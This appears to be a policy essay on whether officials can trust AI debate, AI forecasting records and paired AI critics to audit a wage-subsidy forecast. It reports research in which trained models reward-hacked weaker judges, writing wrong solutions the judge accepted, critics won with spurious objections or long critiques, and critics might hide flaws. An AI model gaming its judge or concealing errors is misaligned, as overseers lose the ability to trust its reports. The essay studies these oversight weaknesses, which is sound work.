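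### A better critic and a judge who checks

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an AI proposes a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and another copy of it, the critic, either agrees or objects. A weaker AI then judges whether the solution is right. Elasky and colleagues tried five pairs of models and scored the judges, giving equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones.

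Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. In those three pairs, the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones.

In the successes, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. One judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only from a consultant. When it also heard from a critic, it summarised the disagreement instead of settling it, and did its own checking in only 31% of its correct verdicts.

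Elasky and colleagues argue that debate needs both conditions. This is plausible because a judge gains nothing from a critic who knows no more than the judge does, or from objections the judge never looks into. But in every pair, either both conditions held or neither did, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models.

A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In the theory of debate, though, the later rounds are essential because they narrow a dispute to a leaf claim. These problems may have been small enough for the critic to point directly to the mistake. A wage-subsidy analysis with thousands of steps would be a better test of the later rounds.

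A ministry could check both conditions before relying on debate. It could plant errors to see whether System B finds flaws that the officials miss, then see whether the officials open the records that B cites. But unlike a judge of computer code, an official can't run a program to check an objection about how employers will behave.

### Advisers who may change their minds

Debaters have to defend their side even when they realise it is wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which two AI advisers who disagree can each adopt the other's answer. They look for the point their disagreement depends on and examine the evidence on it. A weaker AI judge then reads the exchange and decides.

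The test used 620 expert-level questions on which the advisers had disagreed and exactly one of them was right. Judges averaged 19.6% without help, 49.2% after debate, 57.0% when the advisers made their cases separately, and 62.1% after the collaborative discussion. Debate therefore helped judges less than hearing separate cases did.

This is weaker evidence against debate than it looks, because the collaborative method hardly uses the judge. The advisers nearly always agreed in the end, and one judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The result therefore mostly measures how often the advisers agreed on the truth. A judge who always followed the better adviser of each pair, without any discussion, would have averaged 64.6%.

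Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are broadly honest. If they are, letting them settle their differences makes sense and could save a ministry's officials a lot of reading. But the method gives no protection if both systems favor the same wrong answer. If System A and System B both favored approving the subsidy, they would agree that it would raise employment by three points, and the ministry would probably believe them.

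### When the arguers aim for the verdict

The debaters in these experiments followed instructions to argue well, but nobody had trained them against the judge. Such training rewards whatever persuades the judge, including things unrelated to the truth. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to earn high scores without doing its task well.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as a judge to score its solutions. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The solutions improved at first, but then accuracy fell while the scores kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

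Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers scored the solutions against the known answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the peak being higher, because without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop. Anyone training an AI to write policy analyses would have this problem, because the outcomes take years to arrive.

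Without a strict word limit, the critic wrote longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, even though many of the solutions were right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The researchers think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. They also warn that a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. System B could explain in 150 words that an earlier subsidy was temporary, but it might need many pages to show that a statistical method was unsuitable.

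The researchers told one version of the critic to confirm correct solutions, but they rewarded it for winning, and by late in training it rarely conceded. In another test, they rewarded the critic only for persuading the judge of the right verdict, and it learned slowly. This is a problem for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge is stubborn or unreliable. The paper also discusses a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, although the solutions became more accurate.

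### Style and speaking order

Human judges have weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in styles designed to exploit known biases, without changing the facts of the story. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit, with a small bonus for getting it right.

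The change in style moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). It could help a lying debater as well as an honest one. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an arbitrary change of style would probably have less effect. But training a debater to win also selects for whatever sways a judge, so the figure may be a fair guide to what a trained debater could achieve.

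Only 30% of participants could say which side had used the biased style. Of those, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of everyone else. People who based their verdicts on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who gave other reasons. Careful readers may be better at both spotting the style and judging the debate, so it isn't clear that telling officials to look for tricks or concentrate on evidence would make them as accurate.

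Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from speaking order, because each story always had the same order. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke second may just have been harder. A ministry could avoid this problem by showing half of its officials the arguments in the opposite order.

### Persuasion without an opponent

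When a company presents its AI's analysis to ministers and nobody argues the other side, the company is in the position of a consultant. The best evidence on how persuasive AI can be in that position comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In its experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted about nine minutes on average.

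The most persuasive of the ordinary models moved people's opinions by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month after people talked with one model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Giving the model information about the individual made much less difference, adding less than one point.

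Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The more persuasive methods produced more factual claims per conversation, so officials shouldn't treat a large amount of evidence as a sign that an analysis is right.

The study measured changes of opinion on issues that often have no correct answer, so a 12-point change isn't necessarily a mistake. It also doesn't show what would have happened if a second AI had challenged the false claims. The COVID-19 experiment suggests that an opponent would help, since having one kept many people from giving up correct answers.

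Holland, Zhu and Xue argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that a debater can steer a judge's other beliefs even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. An opposing debater may therefore not be enough to keep those beliefs accurate.

### What carries over to policy

None of these experiments used policy forecasts, and a search found no debate experiment that did. Researchers have mostly chosen questions whose answers they can look up or compute. For example, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) tests several kinds of debate and consultancy on 100 school mathematics questions. The claims about COVID-19 come closest to policy, but scientific papers had already settled them, and no such papers exist for the effects of a new wage subsidy.

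The arguments were also short. The debates about unfamiliar technologies contained at most 600 words, which would leave ten words for each of the 60 claims behind the employment forecast. Flaws are easier to hide in long arguments, so judges might do worse with them than they did in these experiments. However, judges with weeks to spend might do better than people who read one debate online.

The debaters weren't superhuman either. In the programming experiments, the debaters could solve 65% to 74% of the problems alone, and the judges could solve 52% to 65%. Some of the other gaps were larger, but human experts could have checked all the answers. We don't know whether the benefits of debate would grow or shrink if the debaters were far beyond any expert, because they could find more flaws in their opponents' arguments but could also be better at hiding the flaws in false arguments of their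 own.

The most direct comparison with a public decision is how reliable the verdict has to be. At 50,000 a year per additional worker, the wage subsidy brings a net benefit of about 0.8 billion a year if β, the response of youth employment to wage costs, is 0.4, and wastes about 3.5 billion if β is 0.1. If those are the only two possibilities, approving the subsidy is worthwhile on average only when the chance that β is 0.4 is at least

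3.5 ÷ (3.5 + 0.8) ≈ 81%.

If ministers start out thinking the two values equally likely, a favourable verdict from a judge who is right 57.6% of the time raises the chance of the favourable value from 50% to 57.6%. They should still reject the subsidy. Neither the 70.1% accuracy from the COVID-19 debates nor the 75% accuracy of the most confident judges of unfamiliar technologies would be enough to change that. The researchers who ran the physics debates in 2020 wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

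Using more judges would help if their errors were independent. If each judge were right 57.6% of the time, a majority vote of about 35 judges would be right 81% of the time, and a vote of about 115 would be right 95% of the time. But officials who read the same debate can all be misled by the same argument. If a change in style like the one in the detective stories lowered each judge's accuracy by 8.6 points, to 49%, adding more judges would make the panel slightly less accurate. If a misleading argument lowered each judge's accuracy to 45%, a panel of 115 would be wrong about 86% of the time.

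Researchers could test debate on policy directly by having two AI systems debate the findings of randomised trials of employment schemes, using trials that have finished but whose results aren't public yet. Officials would give their verdicts before publication, and the results would show which verdicts were right. To find out whether officials can resist deception, the researchers would also need to train some debaters to win with the wrong answer. This would test judgements about short-term effects in places that had already tried the scheme, which is easier than predicting the effect of a new national subsidy five years ahead.

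## Do forecasting records reach the questions that policy turns on?

If officials can't tell from a debate which system to believe, they can look at how often each has been right. AI systems now have public forecasting records, and the best systems are about as accurate as the most accurate humans. But these records mostly cover forecasts of events a few months away, so they provide little evidence of how well a system can predict the effects of a new policy.

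### How ForecastBench compares AI with people

Superforecasters are people whom researchers have singled out for unusually accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with AI systems on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Half the questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute converts each forecaster's Brier score into an index:

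index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. In October, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose language models a little over 61, according to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). A forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all happened would score 68.9. Matching superforecasters is therefore impressive, but still far from predicting events with certainty.

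The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. The difference in accuracy between it and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

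The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, while the AI systems have been answering newer questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also objects that the humans worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. A ministry that hired a team might therefore get better forecasts than the human benchmark suggests. The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but a search in early December found no results from it.

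### How much comes from the market price

ForecastBench normally shows forecasters a recent market price with each market question, so a system can do fairly well by copying that price. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who submitted every price unchanged in August would have scored about 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

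Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters appeared to beat it, and luck could produce about two such results in so many tests. Luck is a less likely explanation for these two, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. But the superforecasters' result rests on just 57 questions.

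The institute also ran its own general-purpose models with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than that of always forecasting 50%. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) similarly found that leading language models add almost no information to the price, while superforecasters add at least ten times as much. This matters to a ministry because there is no market price for the effect of an untried wage subsidy.

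Specialised systems may also rely on market prices. The Financial Times tested one on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, and it did no better or worse than the market. Good Judgment points out that the system relied heavily on market-based trackers, according to its own explanations.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a fairer comparison, in which its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In the spring 2026 tournament, which Metaculus describes in detail, the two groups shared 99 questions, including how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on other questions and compared them with ten professionals. On yes-or-no questions, it used each team's median probability. The head-to-head score for such a question is

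100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened).

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 (p = 0.935) for the summer tournament. On a yes-or-no question, −20.03 would mean that the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, while −0.26 would mean about 0.3% higher.

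A negligible difference doesn't prove the teams are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the spring result ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals might have had an advantage of about 5%, or the bots a smaller one. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

Combining more bots made the forecasts worse. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, so a ministry shouldn't average every system it can find.

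A bot led Metaculus's separate summer cup in late August. A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argued that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament results support this change of view. For events in the next few months, a ministry can reasonably treat the best AI systems as roughly equal to top human forecasters.

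### Five years ahead

The wage-subsidy forecast is for five years ahead. ForecastBench collected its first human forecasts in 2024, so nobody yet knows how well the AI systems it tests forecast over that period.

Skill at short-term forecasts may not carry over to long-term questions. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, notes that forecasters get little practice at long-term questions because the answers take years to arrive. They may also learn habits that only work in the short term, such as expecting things to change slowly. Metaculus, for example, tells its own bots in their standard instructions that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". A status quo that has a 2% chance of being upset each month has a 98% chance of lasting one month but only a 30% chance of lasting five years.

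The evidence on long-range forecasts is thin and mostly discouraging. The pundits Philip Tetlock studied were far too confident about their ten-year scenarios, but they weren't superforecasters, so the best forecasters might do better. A more recent example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reports that the essay's technical forecasts held up, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. This is only one person's record, but it suggests that a ministry should ask for separate scores on technology and on society.

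Agreement between forecasters cannot replace a long-term record. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes asking for the chance that respiratory infections such as colds would halve in the United States by 2040. An AI system from the company FutureSearch said 7%, one from the company Preseen said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. These estimates may all be right, or they may rest on the same mistaken reasoning about slow change, and nobody can score them until 2040.

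A faster test is to ask a model about past events whose outcomes are missing from its training data. For instance, testers could train a model only on text from before 2021 and ask it about employment in 2026. They would have to keep later information out of that text, and the result might not apply to a newer model trained on more data. Sempere considers such shortcuts useful but imperfect.

### Few comparable cases

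Forecasters often start with how frequently similar events have happened. A system that forecasts a share price can use thousands of earlier trading days, but a ministry considering a wage subsidy might find only six comparable ones. Suppose four of the six raised youth employment by at least two points. The success rate is 67%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 96%. With 400 successes in 600 subsidies, the interval would be about 63% to 70%.

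It is also hard to tell who forecasts well from only a few cases. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 elections. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for the Polymarket prediction market. One race was still undecided when Good Judgment published these figures. If the other candidate won it, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. The superforecasters would stay ahead, but that single result would change their score by more than the published gap between them and the market.

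A large record can hide poor performance on the questions that matter. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered them nearly settled. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

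Good forecasters have failed to predict recent progress in AI, a subject with few precedents. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists this forecast among their failures. One such surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but Todd found errors in the same direction across many forecasts.

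Superforecasters may have underestimated AI forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February 2026 their median prediction was that AI would beat their score by 2028. Less than five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched them. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger mention in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the election forecaster Nate Silver had expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters.

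### The path not taken

A ministry can observe employment with a subsidy or without it, but not both. A conditional forecast, which assumes that Parliament adopts the subsidy, can be accurate and still mislead ministers about the subsidy's effect, because parliaments tend to adopt policies in particular circumstances, and those circumstances may themselves affect employment.

Suppose Parliament is more likely to adopt the subsidy when the economy is growing, because the government can afford it then. The last two columns give the chance that youth employment rises by two points.

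| Economy | Chance of this economy | Chance that Parliament adopts the subsidy | Chance of the rise with the subsidy | Chance of the rise without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 50% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Shrinking | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The subsidy adds ten percentage points to the chance in either economy. But if Parliament adopts it, there is an 80% chance that the economy is growing, and if Parliament rejects it, there is only a 20% chance. The correct conditional forecasts are therefore

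if Parliament adopts: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

if Parliament rejects: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%.

The forecasts differ by 40 points, but the subsidy causes only 10 of those points. A forecaster who gave these figures for 100 countries in this position would be well calibrated and deserve a good score. But a minister who read the 40 points as the effect of the subsidy would overstate that effect fourfold.

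The error can even make a harmful policy look good. Suppose the subsidy lowers the chance of a rise by five points in either economy, to 55% and 5%. The correct forecast is then 45% if Parliament adopts it, still above the 20% if Parliament rejects it. A helpful subsidy can also look harmful if parliaments mostly adopt subsidies in recessions. If the adoption chances in the table were swapped, the chance of a rise would be 30% with the helpful subsidy and 50% without it.

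Alexander gives a similar example about an American party choosing a presidential candidate. A forecaster might give a socialist a 90% chance of winning if nominated and a moderate 50%, because the party would nominate a socialist only in an economic crisis that made voters turn against the government. The moderate might still be the better candidate in every situation the party could face.

AI systems may also be worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested them about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts told him that the systems still trailed top superforecasters on these questions, but the experts expected gradual improvement. The institute is working on a new test.

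### Separating the policy from its circumstances

If a lottery decided whether to adopt the subsidy, the decision would not be evidence about the economy. The conditional forecasts in the example would then be 45% with the subsidy and 35% without it, and the 10-point difference would be the true effect. A parliament is unlikely to decide national policy this way, but a ministry could use a lottery to choose which towns take part in a pilot. It could ask System A beforehand to predict the difference in employment between those towns and the others, and then measure the actual difference.

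A pilot's result can still be wrong for a national scheme. Suppose employment rises by two points in the subsidised half of the towns, but one of those points comes from firms taking business from the other half, where employment falls by one. The pilot would show a difference of three points between the two halves. A national subsidy would raise employment by only one point, because there would be no unsubsidised towns to take business from. System A could predict the pilot's result perfectly and still be wrong about the national policy if it ignored this shift of business between towns.

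A ministry could also ask for the effect directly. FutureSearch added explicitly causal forecasts to its product after Alexander sent the company a draft. But the ministry can't score such a forecast against events, because it never sees what would have happened otherwise. The experts who spoke to Alexander suggested listing the relevant circumstances and asking for forecasts under each combination, changing only the policy. In the example, System A would report 70% against 60% for a growing economy and 20% against 10% for a shrinking one.

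Ten yes-or-no circumstances would make 1,024 combinations, which is a lot of work for a person but little for an AI system. The ministry would still have to trust that the list contained every circumstance that mattered. Alexander knows of at least one company that does something similar, but he knows of no studies of how well it works.

The institute is therefore testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure its effect, which they can't do with a real policy. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting an economy, but Alexander hopes that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts will be similar in both. A ministry shouldn't assume this, because the game's rules are fixed, while employers can change how they respond to a policy.

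### Predicting the results of experiments

Randomised experiments measure cause and effect, so a record of predicting their results would be more relevant to policy than a record of predicting elections. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate people's responses in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies, whose results could not have been in its training data.

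This is encouraging, because the model was predicting the effects of a treatment and not just which outcomes were common. But survey experiments usually measure what people say soon after reading something, whereas the ministry needs to know what employers will do over five years. A high correlation also doesn't mean the predicted sizes are right. If every prediction were twice the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. The model would forecast a rise of 3 points when the true rise was 1.5, and ministers who needed a rise of at least 2.6 points would wrongly approve the subsidy.

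### Certifying an AI's opinions

Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, has proposed using forecasting records to decide when an AI should give opinions. AI companies mostly train their models to stay neutral on controversial questions. Alexander thinks this wastes the models' judgement on some of the questions where it could help most, but he doesn't want companies, governments or angry customers to choose the models' opinions. He suggests that someone could certify whichever method of reasoning predicts best on a forecasting benchmark, and AI systems could use it to form beliefs about contested subjects.

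Under this proposal, an AI would describe to a voter what the country might look like under each candidate and discuss which outcome was better, without telling the voter whom to support. A ministry could likewise ask only for forecasts of jobs gained and lost, and weigh them itself.

Alexander doubts that a good forecasting record is enough for long-term, society-wide or very unusual questions. AI forecasters should easily beat the average person at predicting the effects of mass immigration over many decades, but Alexander isn't sure they would beat a smart person whom the reader already trusts.

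Alexander also asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI. Alexander's own movement was spending heavily to bring about such a treaty. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander decided that the systems were probably not good at this kind of question, but admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they seriously challenged a belief.

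Alexander may have been right about the treaty, but officials could make the same excuse about any forecast they disliked. A certificate would be more useful if it stated in advance which questions it covered and gave separate scores for different subjects, time horizons and kinds of question. Otherwise a minister could cite the certificate when the forecast favoured the subsidy and call the question too unusual when it didn't.

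Certification would also give companies a known target. The theorems on expert tests show that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass many tests that look demanding. Alexander suggests letting rival AI systems bet against each other in prediction markets and trusting the winners. This would make the certificate harder to game, but only for observable events. A market can pay out on the employment rate in five years, but not on what the rate would have been without the subsidy.

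Pilots could supply a more relevant record. A certifying body could collect forecasts before randomised employment pilots began, then score them against the measured differences between people or places with and without the scheme. Telling a good forecaster from a poor one can take dozens of independent results. No single ministry runs that many pilots in a few years, but governments could pool their results.

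## Can the public trust whoever supplies the opposing argument?

Debate protects a weak judge only if the second system can find the first one's errors and has an incentive to expose them. Tests that compare forecasters likewise need a rival with information the first forecaster lacks. A ministry that can't audit a superhuman analysis alone therefore depends on whoever supplies System B. If System B makes the same mistakes as System A, or its supplier wants the same outcome, the ministry has no independent second opinion. Even if System B is a good critic, citizens may ask why a debate between two AI systems should decide government policy.

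### What a second critic adds

Suppose two AI critics check policy analyses, and each misses 20% of the flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss only 20% × 20% = 4%. If they always miss the same flaws, both miss 20% and the second critic adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers the cases in between:

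share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the critics' individual miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. For these two critics, the rate at which both miss is 4% + 16% × ρ, or 12% if the correlation is 0.5.

The correlation matters most when neither critic objects. Suppose half of all analyses contain a serious flaw, and the critics never object to a sound one. If one critic doesn't object, the chance of a flaw falls from 50% to about 17%. If two independent critics don't object, it falls to about 4%, but if ρ is 0.5, it falls only to about 11%.

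### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%. Random picking understates how much agreement to expect, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But more accurate models shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether models had the same developer or design.

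*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model as right 67% of the time. A ministry that used a weaker AI to judge a debate would need to check that the judge didn't resemble one debater more than the other.

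The models in those studies are now old, but newer ones share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two AI responses. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a second set of comparisons, their average accuracy was only 71%, and their majority vote was slightly less accurate, at 68%.

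Buying the critic from a different company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. Gorbett and colleagues examined the internal activity of 15 models for signs of whether they treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the models were read with another method. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a ministry would learn more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

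A weaker critic can be more useful than a second strong one. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a correlation of only 0.07. The small models were right about 66% of the time. By the formula above, two leading models that each err 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56, would err together in about 4.8% of cases. A leading model and a small one would err together in about 3.6%. But the small model would disagree with the leading one in about 35% of cases, and the leading model would be right in seven out of eight of those. Someone would have to sort the useful objections from the rest, and a debate could help if the small model had to say exactly where the flaw was.

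Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two well-informed forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance will both be wrong in the same direction if it doesn't happen. Still, a forecaster who nearly always agrees with System A is a poor choice for a comparative test.

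### Why more critics may not help

If the ministry consulted a panel of models, it might get far fewer independent judgments than the panel has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a panel of 32 was equivalent to about two independent votes on three language tasks.

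*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows why adding judges eventually stops helping. In their model, each judge's opinion has a part shared by all the judges and a part of its own. A majority vote among many judges averages away the individual parts but leaves the shared part. Li and Hai estimated the correlation between the underlying opinions of models from different families at about 0.6. At that correlation, a majority vote of infinitely many judges who are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong about 14% of the time. Asking one model the same question three times and taking the majority answer made almost no difference.

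In a debate, one critic who finds a flaw can show it to the judge even if most critics miss it, so the main concern is how often they all miss it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. When Chen asked hard science questions without multiple-choice options, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7%. Policy questions don't come with a list of options either. A vote could not have picked the right answer to the questions that every model failed, but a critic might still have shown that an answer was wrong without knowing the right one.

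A ministry can measure how often two critics miss the same flaws by planting flaws in sound analyses. Suppose it plants 200 and each critic misses 20% of them. They would both miss about eight if their misses were independent, but about 24 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to check for shared errors when nobody knows the answer. The ministry could ask both critics whether the wage subsidy will raise youth employment by at least two points and, in a separate question, whether the increase will be less than two points. If both critics accept both claims, they must share an error. With models' written answers, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data. Like other consistency checks, it can't detect a shared error when both critics accept the false claim and reject the true one.

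### Critics with the wrong aims

A critic can also find a flaw and not report it. If one company sells the ministry both systems, it has little reason to build a System B that discredits System A. Testing System B with planted flaws may not reveal this, since it could report every flaw in the test and still withhold some when a contract worth billions is at stake.

A competitor would be more motivated to find flaws, but it might also attack sound analyses to win the next contract. Unfounded objections are less dangerous than missed flaws if the judge can check each objection. But the judge often can't check objections about how employers will behave, so a competitor could block a good policy.

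### Being right and having the right to decide

If tests showed that an audit by two AI systems gives the right verdict 95% of the time, ministers would have good reason to believe its verdicts. But the audit's approval alone wouldn't entitle the government to tax people to pay for the subsidy.

An audit needs more than reliability to have authority, but public acceptance doesn't make it reliable. Millions of citizens could watch the two systems debate on television, follow every word and accept the result, yet still be wrong almost half the time, like the people who judged debates about unfamiliar technologies.

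### The case for relying on checks that few people understand

People already depend on many checks they can't follow. Lange (2025) points out in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that we trust doctors, lawyers and auditors, often without understanding any of their reasons. Mathematicians rely on Lean's kernel to check proofs that nobody has read. If an AI system is right 90% of the time and an official 60%, the official who overrules the system whenever they disagree will be right only 60% of the time.

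People can also come to trust a protocol through tests that outsiders understand. If an audit rejected all of 300 analyses with known flaws, the testers could be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of flawed analyses like those. Trade unions, employers and opposition parties could each contribute flawed analyses to the test without having to understand how the audit finds the flaws.

Lange nevertheless rejects the view that people should replace their own judgement with a reliable AI's. Users should normally defer, but should hold back or reconsider in any of these cases:

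- the question lies outside the area where the AI has been validated;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- the user has independent evidence that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

These conditions would rule out automatic deference on the wage subsidy, because nobody has validated AI systems on the five-year effects of new national policies. Waiting for another authority to disagree is a weak safeguard if the available authorities make the same errors.

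### Estlund's objection

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government's authority, so it needs another justification.

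Estlund argues that this justification must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, which excludes the crazy and the vicious but includes many people who are mistaken. So even if the pope knew God's will, Catholics would not be entitled to impose their doctrine on atheists. In an exchange on Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund added that educated people might share a trait that distorts their moral judgement and that nobody has thought to check. Because this worry is reasonable, their education can't justify their rule to everyone. Citizens could have the same worry about AI critics, with more evidence, since researchers have measured the errors these systems share.

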